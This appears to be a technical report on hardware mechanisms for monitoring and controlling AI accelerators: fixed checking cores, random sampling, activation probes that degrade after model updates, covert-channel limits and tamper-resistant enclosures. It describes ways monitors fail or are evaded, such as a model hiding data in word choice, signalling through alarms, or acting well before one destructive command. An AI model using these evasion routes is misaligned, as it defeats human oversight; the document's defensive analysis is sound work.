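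All these monitors run as software on the accelerator they monitor. The measurements suggest that checking activations takes little arithmetic, but they don't include the bandwidth needed to carry the activations to an isolated circuit.

### Sending summaries

A core can receive much less data if other circuits summarize it first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that guarantee processors combine their records into statements, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. An inspector could then check whether training stayed under a limit without learning the exact amount or anything else about the model.

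When chips exchange results, adding up their running totals can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps only a running total, B reports 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, for a total of 5,000. The correct total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. When a new list of counts arrives, the interlock keeps the higher count for each chip.

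For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 MB. An interlock would send the list ahead of each transfer, which would take about 33 microseconds at NVLink speed. A developer could still hide earlier work by stopping just below the limit, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back data from outside the system for months unless an auditor has approved it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in this way would take at least 30 months.

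A fuller summary would describe every *kernel*, the small program that an accelerator runs for each step of its work. Petrie and Aarne estimate ten kernels per second at 1 kB each, or 10 kB per second for each accelerator. One core could handle that easily. But if every core in a group of 100,000 accelerators had to store the whole group's records, each core would receive 1 GB per second.

A hijacked chip could list harmless kernels instead of the real ones. Supply current is harder to falsify because a sensor can measure it without the accelerator's cooperation, and Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current recordings from an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI, including training hidden in what the operator declared to be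 ordinary use. A sensor taking ten million two-byte readings per second would produce 20 MB per second, a seventh of the data rate of the activations from one layer of Llama. Current readings may help distinguish training from answering questions, but they do not reveal the content of the answers.

Another option is to test the accelerator at unpredictable times. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) suggests using short, memory-heavy tasks, each based on a fresh random number, so that a chip secretly busy with something else might answer late. The experiments did not run the tests continuously, and formal time limits for each type of chip remain future work.

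### Checking at random

Instead of checking everything superficially, a core can check a few items thoroughly. If a fraction p of all items is bad and the core picks n items at random, its chance of finding at least one bad item is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.**

With p = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The result hardly depends on the total number of items. HC1 could write about 2.9 million answers of 500 tokens in a day, so 300 checks a day would be about one every five minutes. The second model would then average about 14 billion multiplications per second instead of 136 trillion, and nine multipliers would be enough, though it would still need room for all its weights.

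The day's 300 checks can reveal that bad answers are common, but they would miss almost all of them. If 1% of the day's answers were bad, the checks would find, on average, three of about 29,000. If only one answer were bad, the chance of catching it would be about one in 10,000. To catch a single bad answer with 95% probability, the core would have to check 95% of all answers.

Random checks therefore suit violations that continue for a long time, such as a hidden training run or a model swapped for another. They are a poor defence against an AI agent that behaves well for weeks and then sends one destructive command. To catch that one, the core has to inspect every command.

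Sampling also fails if the accelerator can predict which items the core will check, or change them afterwards. The core needs a source of random numbers that the changeable part can neither read nor influence. The accelerator should also commit to its records before the core chooses which to check, for instance by sending the core a hash of each answer. At 32 bytes per hash, this takes about 1.1 kB per second in the HC1 example. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that combines random sampling with records fixed in advance. The design also separates the powerful hardware that repeats calculations from a minimal trusted part that only hashes, compares and controls what information passes. Those three tasks are much closer to what a fixed core could do than repeating the calculations is.

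The core can also check a sample of the arithmetic. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes nearly 17 million multiplications, but recomputing one of the 4,096 results takes only 4,096. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the 192 compute units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's work. These checks can reveal that an accelerator is not doing the declared calculations, but not whether the declared calculations are harmless.

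Petrie and Aarne apply the same idea to network traffic when an interlock is too slow to authenticate all of it:

1. The sending and receiving interlocks secretly share a key and a random starting number.
2. Both use the number to work out which blocks of data will carry a genuine authentication code. The other blocks carry a fake one.
3. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine codes.

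The data travels unencrypted, but an attacker who alters a block can't tell whether its code is genuine. If one block in a hundred has a genuine code, the work falls by a factor of about a hundred. However, the encryption circuit must run all the time, or its power use could reveal which blocks matter. The response to an altered block also has to be somewhat unpredictable, because otherwise an attacker could change blocks one at a time to learn which ones the receiver checks.

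### On the path or beside it

A core on the data path can hold each item until the check finishes, which blocks any bad output it recognises but delays everything. A core beside the path reads a copy and adds no delay, but some of the bad output has already left by the time it reacts.

At HC1's speed, a core that takes ten milliseconds to react lets 170 tokens through, which is a substantial paragraph of text. A command to delete a database might take 20 tokens, which HC1 generates in 1.2 milliseconds, so the core would react much too late to stop it.

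Some existing software checks are also too slow for fast models. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) describes a classifier that detects when a model has started repeating itself uselessly. The classifier takes about 5 milliseconds, while a model with 8 billion weights took 41 milliseconds to produce one token in the same tests. Running the check once every 32 tokens would therefore slow generation by only about 0.4%, according to the paper's estimate for a slightly smaller model. On HC1, 32 tokens take 1.9 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond check would fall further behind with every group of tokens.

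A hardwired classifier could be much faster. With two multipliers at 1.7 GHz, a core could process one token's activations from all 32 layers in 39 microseconds, while HC1 takes 59 microseconds to produce the next token. If the core holds back only the finished token during the check, the chip still runs at full speed and the text arrives 39 microseconds late. The rate falls to about 10,000 tokens per second if the model must wait for the check before starting the next token.

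A core placed closer to the compute units would delay the model more often. If it held up each of the model's 32 layers for one microsecond, each token would take 32 microseconds longer, and the model would slow to about 11,000 tokens per second.

A core on the path also needs a buffer for the data it holds back. Ten milliseconds of HC1's output tokens fit into about 360 bytes. The same duration of activations from all layers would need 45 MB, and of an H100's memory traffic, 30 GB. Holding data back is therefore practical for output tokens but not for memory traffic.

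Designers can combine the two positions. A core could let ordinary text pass immediately while it reads a copy, and hold back only commands to other machines, where a short delay matters little and a mistake may be irreversible. The core would need a hardwired way to tell the two apart, such as a separate output for commands, because a model could otherwise disguise a command as text.

### The core's outgoing channel

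A core that reads prompts, answers or weights is well placed to leak them. If it has a hidden flaw or a back door, or if its manufacturer is dishonest, it could send out a copy of everything it reads over a fast outgoing connection. Sending out a 500 GB model would take five seconds through a network controller at 100 GB per second, about a year and a half at 10 kB per second, and about 30,000 years at one 32-byte message per minute.

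*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that the chip has to send out about 10 kB of data to request its licences, and that even this small output may raise concerns about leaks, especially in data centres with no outside connection.

A narrow channel also limits how much information the model can send out through the core. Suppose the core reports either "normal" or "alarm" once per second. A model that deliberately triggered alarms could send at most one bit per second, or one token every 17 seconds. If the core also sent the suspicious text with each alarm, the model could put any message in that text.

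Because even a slow channel can carry a key, the messages also need a fixed format that the chip's owner can check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for a whole data centre that works this way. The gateway copies all traffic that enters or leaves and sends an outside inspector only hashes of it. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of every hash, which the operator can recompute to confirm that it carries no other information. A separate device controlled by the operator forwards the hashes at regular times, so that their timing cannot carry a message.

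The gateway also removes hidden signals from the data centre's own traffic. It overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender could choose freely, then buffers the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a ten-millisecond buffer on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, an attacker could still send about 19 bits per interval, or 1,900 bits per second, by varying the number of packets in each interval. Fixing the number and order of packets for each connection would remove most of this remaining capacity.

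Hidden data is harder to remove from the answers themselves, because a model can encode it in its choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain undetected even if an inspector later repeated the calculation. That would be 1,700 bits per second for HC1, and 40 million bits per second for 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Even a core that reads every token can miss such a leak. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, because an inspector could then treat any difference as suspicious.

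When Cankaya and colleagues published the design in April 2026, they had simulated the gateway in software but not built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second. Chat services typically add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, which would raise HC1's 36 kB per second to 3.4 MB (27 million bits) per second. The simulation could keep up with one such chip, but a single data-centre link can be about 2,500 times as fast as the simulation. Other researchers have cleaned packets at that speed with modified network switches, so this part of the design looks feasible.

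Tapping the faster connections inside a group of accelerators is less certain to work. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as unresolved whether the optical signal would need amplifying after a splitter and whether manufacturers could make enough taps with sufficient bandwidth. He recommends starting with a demonstration on machines that only run finished models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review of hardware for proving that AI computations are correct, lists committing to data on the network path among seven open problems.

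## What if the fixed core is wrong?

Nobody can alter a fixed core after manufacture, even if its designer finds a mistake. The mistake may be in the specification, the circuit or the manufactured chip, or the core may no longer match a learned system that has changed since.

In the pin example, the error is in the specification, which requires the circuit to stop the accelerator's clock once the voltage has been absent for ten milliseconds. A circuit that correctly implements this restarts its count whenever the voltage returns. An intruder who can apply the voltage for one microsecond every nine milliseconds can therefore keep the chip running, even though the voltage is absent more than 99.9% of the time.

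A circuit can also fail to match a good specification. A counter with 24 bits instead of 25 counts up to 16,777,215 and then returns to zero, so it never reaches the limit of 17 million ticks and the clock never stops. Even if the design is correct, a factory defect or a dishonest employee can leave the chip's clock gate permanently open.

Retraining the model can harm a core that reads the model's activations, because engineers tuned that core's classifier to the old model. The pin core receives nothing from the model, so retraining cannot harm it.

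| What is wrong | Check before manufacture | Check afterwards | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Review by outsiders, simulation | Experience in use | Situations nobody thought of |
| Circuit | Formal verification | Tests through the chip's pins | That the specification is right |
| Manufactured chip | None | Tests, images of sample chips | The state of chips outside the sample |
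| Match with the learned system | Tests on the current model | New tests after every update | Performance on future models |

### Proving that the circuit is right

Formal verification proves mathematically that the description of a circuit meets its specification for every possible input. For the pin core, a computer can do this by checking every case. The 25-bit counter has about 34 million values and the voltage is either present or absent, which makes about 67 million cases. This check would immediately find the 24-bit mistake.

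Ordinary testing can miss rare errors. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, because five entries were missing from a table in the hardware. Programs could avoid the faulty operation, but no update could repair the circuit, and Intel set aside $475 million to replace chips.

Each additional bit doubles the number of cases to check, so larger circuits need logical proofs. An early attempt at such a proof involved Viper, a 32-bit processor that Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed in the 1980s for safety-critical equipment. Its designers kept it small, with three 32-bit registers, a 20-bit program counter, two one-bit flags and no interrupts. The registers, counter and flags hold 118 bits in total, and no computer could try all 2¹¹⁸ combinations. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge instead used a theorem prover,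 a program that checks every step of a logical argument.

Cohn's proofs related the specification of the Viper processor to more detailed descriptions of it, but did not cover the individual gates. She also warned that a proof can only compare descriptions and cannot show that a physical chip matches them. A company that had licensed Viper later sued the Ministry of Defence over claims that the design was proven correct, but the company went out of business before the case came to court.

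Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on the small processors that manage its accelerators. They estimate that designing an open guarantee processor, the updatable checker in their flexHEG proposal, would take 10 to 40 person-years. That processor has to run general programs, encrypt data and store months of logs, so it would be much harder to prove correct than a counter.

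### Checking the finished chip

Publishing the core's design lets outsiders repeat the proof and question the specification. They may be more likely than the pin core's designers to ask what happens if the voltage flickers. But publishing the design doesn't show that the factory built the core to match it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested how well this works. They photographed four chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. The researchers found 37 of the changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million blocks of logic. All three changes they missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features.

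AI accelerators use much finer processes, which makes the comparison harder. But a designer who puts the core on its own chiplet can choose an older process, such as the 40- to 90-nanometre processes where the researchers found every change.

Preparing a chip for this kind of imaging destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. As with random checks of answers, a sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if 1% of the batch is altered. Inspecting the sample can't detect changes that an owner later makes to the other chips.

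Another approach is to manufacture the core in three different factories and let the three versions vote. Petrie and Aarne propose this for guarantee processors. Voting protects against a defect or back door in one version, but all three would share any mistake in the specification.

A working chip can also report on itself by using a private key to sign a statement, for example about which firmware it started. A remote inspector then checks the signature. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration with the company Mithril Security that used this kind of signing on Intel processors. The system let a model's owner lease the model to an untrusted customer, receive reliable reports of its use and switch it off. The Institute cautioned that the system was not necessarily ready to deploy, because of its performance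 and certain hardware attacks.

Such attacks have since become cheap. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, taps the connection between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel processors and used them to forge reports. The forged reports also allowed them to run AI workloads unprotected while Nvidia's confidential computing mode appeared to be on.

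A signature proves only that someone used the key, not that the circuit behind it works or that the key is still inside the chip. To sign reports, the core must also hold a secret that someone could steal.

### When the model changes

Several researchers have tested how well a linear classifier that reads a model's activations works after engineers update the model but not the classifier. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this with two small open models, four kinds of classifier and twelve routine updates. Duan measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random example of what it is meant to detect higher than a random example of anything else. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

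Storing the model's weights with fewer bits did little harm. In 840 tests, the AUC never fell below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable classifier. Fine-tuning did much more harm, lowering the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of the tests, depending on the method, and to below 0.70 in about 14%. Classifiers that detect personal data were affected most.

Duan fine-tuned the models with rank-16 adapters, the same size as in the earlier example of a chip with fixed weights. An adapter on such a chip could therefore spoil a frozen classifier, even if nobody intended it to.

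*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage. Tsatsos trained classifiers for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. In the successors, the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUC on the main test set was only between −0.011 and +0.027.

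This may be because a linear classifier measures activations along only one direction. Its score depends on w·x, where w is the list of its weights and x is the list of activations, so moving x at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Tsatsos studied only classifiers for harmful requests, while Duan included other subjects, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

A core can fail even if the AUC stays the same, because the AUC depends only on how scores rank against each other, while the core compares each score with a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and engineers set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so that 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, the AUC doesn't change. But the threshold is now only 1.33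 standard deviations above the new average, so 9% of harmless prompts exceed it.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect in 18 tests on public models, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms. After the update, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the earlier example's million answers a day, that would be a false alarm about every 0.6 seconds.

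The one large fall was more dangerous. When Mistral AI's 7-billion-weight chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the classifier caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so an engineer who checked only that number would have missed the drop. The core could not rely on the classifier's confidence either. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes tests with simulated changes in a model's internal values. Shire and Kim report that a toxicity classifier fell to the level of guessing while its confidence stayed high.

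Repairs are often easy if engineers can change the classifier. In nine tests on their first group of updates, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which restored the false-alarm rate each time. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both the old and new models and calculated a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. Of the 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

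Neither repair works on a classifier wired into a fixed core. The threshold is in the wiring, and converting the activations amounts to changing the classifier's weights, since

**w·(Ax) = (wA)·x.**

A circuit outside the core could do the conversion, but whoever supplied A would then control what the core receives. For example, if every number in A were zero, all prompts would get the same score.

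The safest remedy is to fix the model in hardware along with the classifier, as on HC1, and leave out adapters. On a chip with changeable weights, the hash check described earlier could restrict the accelerator to the model that engineers tuned the classifier for. Every new model would then need a new chip, but nobody would unknowingly rely on a classifier that no longer worked.

### Whether to allow corrections

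The main argument for a core that nobody can correct is that any way to correct it is also a way to attack it. Thieves can steal a signing key, governments can demand it, and a capable model might persuade the people who hold it. These dangers last as long as the chip is in use. A mistake in a fixed core is there from the start, and years of testing by many people are likely to find it. With a correctable core, each update makes part of that testing obsolete.

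Supporters of this view prefer a core that is permanently too strict to one that an attacker can loosen. A mistake that only makes the core stop the chip too often costs money but causes no harm.

This holds only if the mistake is on the strict side. The 24-bit counter never stops the chip, and no one can repair it. Even a strict mistake can be dangerous in a moving vehicle. Making a core unchangeable doesn't guarantee that it will fail safely, so engineers have to design and verify it to do so. If a core stops the chip too often, customers may also buy accelerators without one.

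Petrie and colleagues want authorised parties to be able to change the rules as new risks appear. One such rule might limit the computing used for training. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After five years, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that needs 32 times the limit today. A limit wired into the chip would still work as designed but would gradually stop serving its purpose.

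David Dalrymple, who devised flexHEG, originally wanted to combine the two approaches. The rules could change, but a permanent bottom layer of firmware would restrict what future rules could contain. It might, for example, forbid any rule that makes a chip report its owner's activity to the authorities.

Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, doubt that this is possible in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language for the rules, an exact definition in that language of what counts as a report or a back door, and permanent firmware that was right on the first attempt. Petrie and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a device before people had used it widely. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

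A permanent fallback has a similar problem. It would guarantee the owner a minimum level of performance that no later rule could take away. Petrie and Aarne point out that a high minimum would leave regulators little control, while a low one would be almost worthless to owners. If someone found a security hole in the fallback version, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

Whether to make a rule permanent depends on how long it is likely to remain right. A maximum voltage depends on the silicon and will suit the chip for its whole life, so it can be permanent. A classifier may be out of date after the next model update, and a limit on training may be out of date within a few years. Putting either in a fixed core makes sense only if the owner will replace the chip when that happens.

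### Updates that several parties approve

A compromise is to fix only a tiny circuit that decides which updates the chip accepts. Petrie and Aarne propose that each update need approval from k of n authorised parties. The chip would go through these steps:

1. It computes a hash of the proposed update.
2. It checks each signature on the hash against its list of authorised parties, and counts each party only once.
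3. It installs the update if at least k signatures are valid.

With five parties and k = 3, an attacker has to steal three keys. If each key has a 5% chance of theft during the chip's life and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The thefts will not be independent if the parties keep their keys in the same type of device or one intruder targets them all.

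Any three of the five parties can also block an urgent repair by refusing to approve it, and if three lose their keys, nobody can update the chip again. Raising k to four makes a malicious update harder to approve, but it also lets any two parties block a good one.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can also change which parties may approve later updates and how many must agree. Three of the five parties could therefore install a rule that puts one of them in sole charge. Wiring the list of parties and the required number of approvals into the silicon prevents this, but makes both permanent. A company would keep its vote after being bought by a rival, and a collapsed government's vote could not pass to its successor.

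Three parties could also sign a special version of an update for a few chosen chips without telling the others. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but it is much harder to prove that a party has not approved one. Petrie and Aarne think that ruling out secret signing would probably require evidence from every device that holds a party's key.

An owner who prefers the old rules can choose not to install new ones, even after they are approved. Petrie and Aarne propose making the accelerator require a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest version it may run. If each licence lasted three months, an owner could avoid a correction for up to that long. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work for the owner. An isolated data centre could receive licences through a data diode, a connection that carries data in only one direction.

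The fixed circuit checks only who approved an update, so the signers have to judge for themselves whether the update is right. Fully proving that code is correct takes time. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, after roughly 20 person-years. Later changes need only part of that effort, but signers who had to close a security hole within days would probably rely on ordinary tests.

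Even the small circuit must stay correct for the life of the chip. An update check can also be faulty, as shown by the weakness in Caliptra's ROM that could let altered firmware past its check. Quantum computers might one day break the type of signature the circuit checks, so Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures designed to resist them.

Trust therefore moves from the designer of the core to the signers, the computers that hold their keys and the people who review the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the signers could be a group of states. They acknowledge that worldwide control over computing could invite abuse, but expect that requiring approval from several major states would make it harder for any one of them to pursue its own aims. Some states might still see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty. As an alternative, they suggest using the chips only to verify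 what their owners have done, without enforcing any rules.

The compromise is much safer if the wiring also limits what an update can change. In the pin example, the wiring might let three of five parties set the delay anywhere from five to twenty milliseconds. Even an attacker with all five keys could then delay the stop by only ten more milliseconds. But this range allows only changes that the designer foresaw. Changing the delay could not repair the core that an intruder defeats with one-microsecond pulses, because that mistake is in the counting rule.

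### How long a correction takes

In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch console. In recovery mode, the ROM accepted messages over USB. One type of message could make it copy up to 65,535 bytes into a much smaller space, which overwrote neighbouring memory. Anyone with physical access to a console could use the flaw to run their own code before the chip checked any signature.

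Nvidia's design allowed small patches to the ROM through fuses, but only in the factory, so Nintendo could protect new consoles but not the more than 14 million already sold. In 2019 another researcher published a boot-ROM flaw in Apple's chips that affected iPhones from the 4S to the X. Attackers could also reach this flaw over USB, and Apple could not fix it with an update either.

Both flaws were in programs that handled complicated messages from outside. The pin core has no program and receives no messages, so it can't have this kind of flaw. A core that reads licences or updates needs some circuitry to interpret them. Fixing the length of every message would have prevented an overflow like the one in the Tegra.

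Replacing faulty accelerators would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, counting from when the manufacturer begins work. This includes one to four years to add a change to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful in frontier development, a range based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The process would take longer if total computing power grew more slowly, because older chips would then make up a larger share of it.

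The estimate is for introducing a new mechanism, but correcting an existing one could take less design time. If a designer put the core's limits in one or two metal layers, as Taalas does with its weights, a corrected version might be ready within months. Even so, this would not speed up the replacement of chips already in data centres, and older accelerators could remain in use for less demanding work long after frontier developers had switched to newer ones.

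Software outside the chip can sometimes temporarily make up for a flaw in the core. If a core permits too much, the operator can add a stricter limit in the system that distributes work to the accelerators. An intruder who controls that system can remove the limit, so until the owner replaces the chips, the protection is no better than that of ordinary software.

### Enclosures against an owner with tools

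Even a correct core is vulnerable to an owner who can cut its wires. Petrie and Aarne therefore want to put the accelerator and its guarantee processor in a secure enclosure, which could also protect a fixed core.

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. Operators could adapt the kinds of seals and cameras used to monitor nuclear material, and data centres usually have cameras already. An expert may be able to defeat a single seal, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators. Tamper evidence works well if the owner fears being caught, but it doesn't stop an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly.

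A *tamper-responsive* enclosure disables the accelerator as soon as it detects a break-in. A fine conducting mesh in the walls changes resistance if someone drills through it, and other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances or sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the mesh and other sensors working when the power is off. To destroy the chip, the enclosure could discharge large capacitors into it, permanently connect thousands of *antifuses* inside it, or ignite a reactive material on its surface. Antifuses have to be part of the chip's design, but capacitors could be added to existing accelerators.

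These mechanisms can also disable healthy accelerators by mistake. If each enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose about a hundred a year.

An enclosure can work without a battery if the chip derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the walls, which change when someone breaks in. Engineers call this a *physically unclonable function*. Reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the key unlocks something the chip needs, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of that firmware could use it on every chip.

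Heat and repairs make all these enclosures harder to build. An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the wall must either be thin enough to sit between the chip and its cooler or let air or liquid through. Enclosing a whole rack is easier, but then any repair requires opening the enclosure. If each of 72 accelerators had a 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 77%. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can stay sealed.

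Manufacturers already sell small security processors in tamper-responsive cases. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. None of these devices has to get rid of as much heat as an AI accelerator does.

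Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the additional cost per chip is hard to estimate. That cost limits how many chips an attacker can open. The billion-dollar secret project in Petrie's off-switch proposal could spend up to $100,000 on each of its 10,000 chips. If opening an enclosure without triggering it costs $10,000 per chip once the method is known, the project would need a tenth of its budget to open them all. At $200,000 per chip, it would run out of money after opening half of them.
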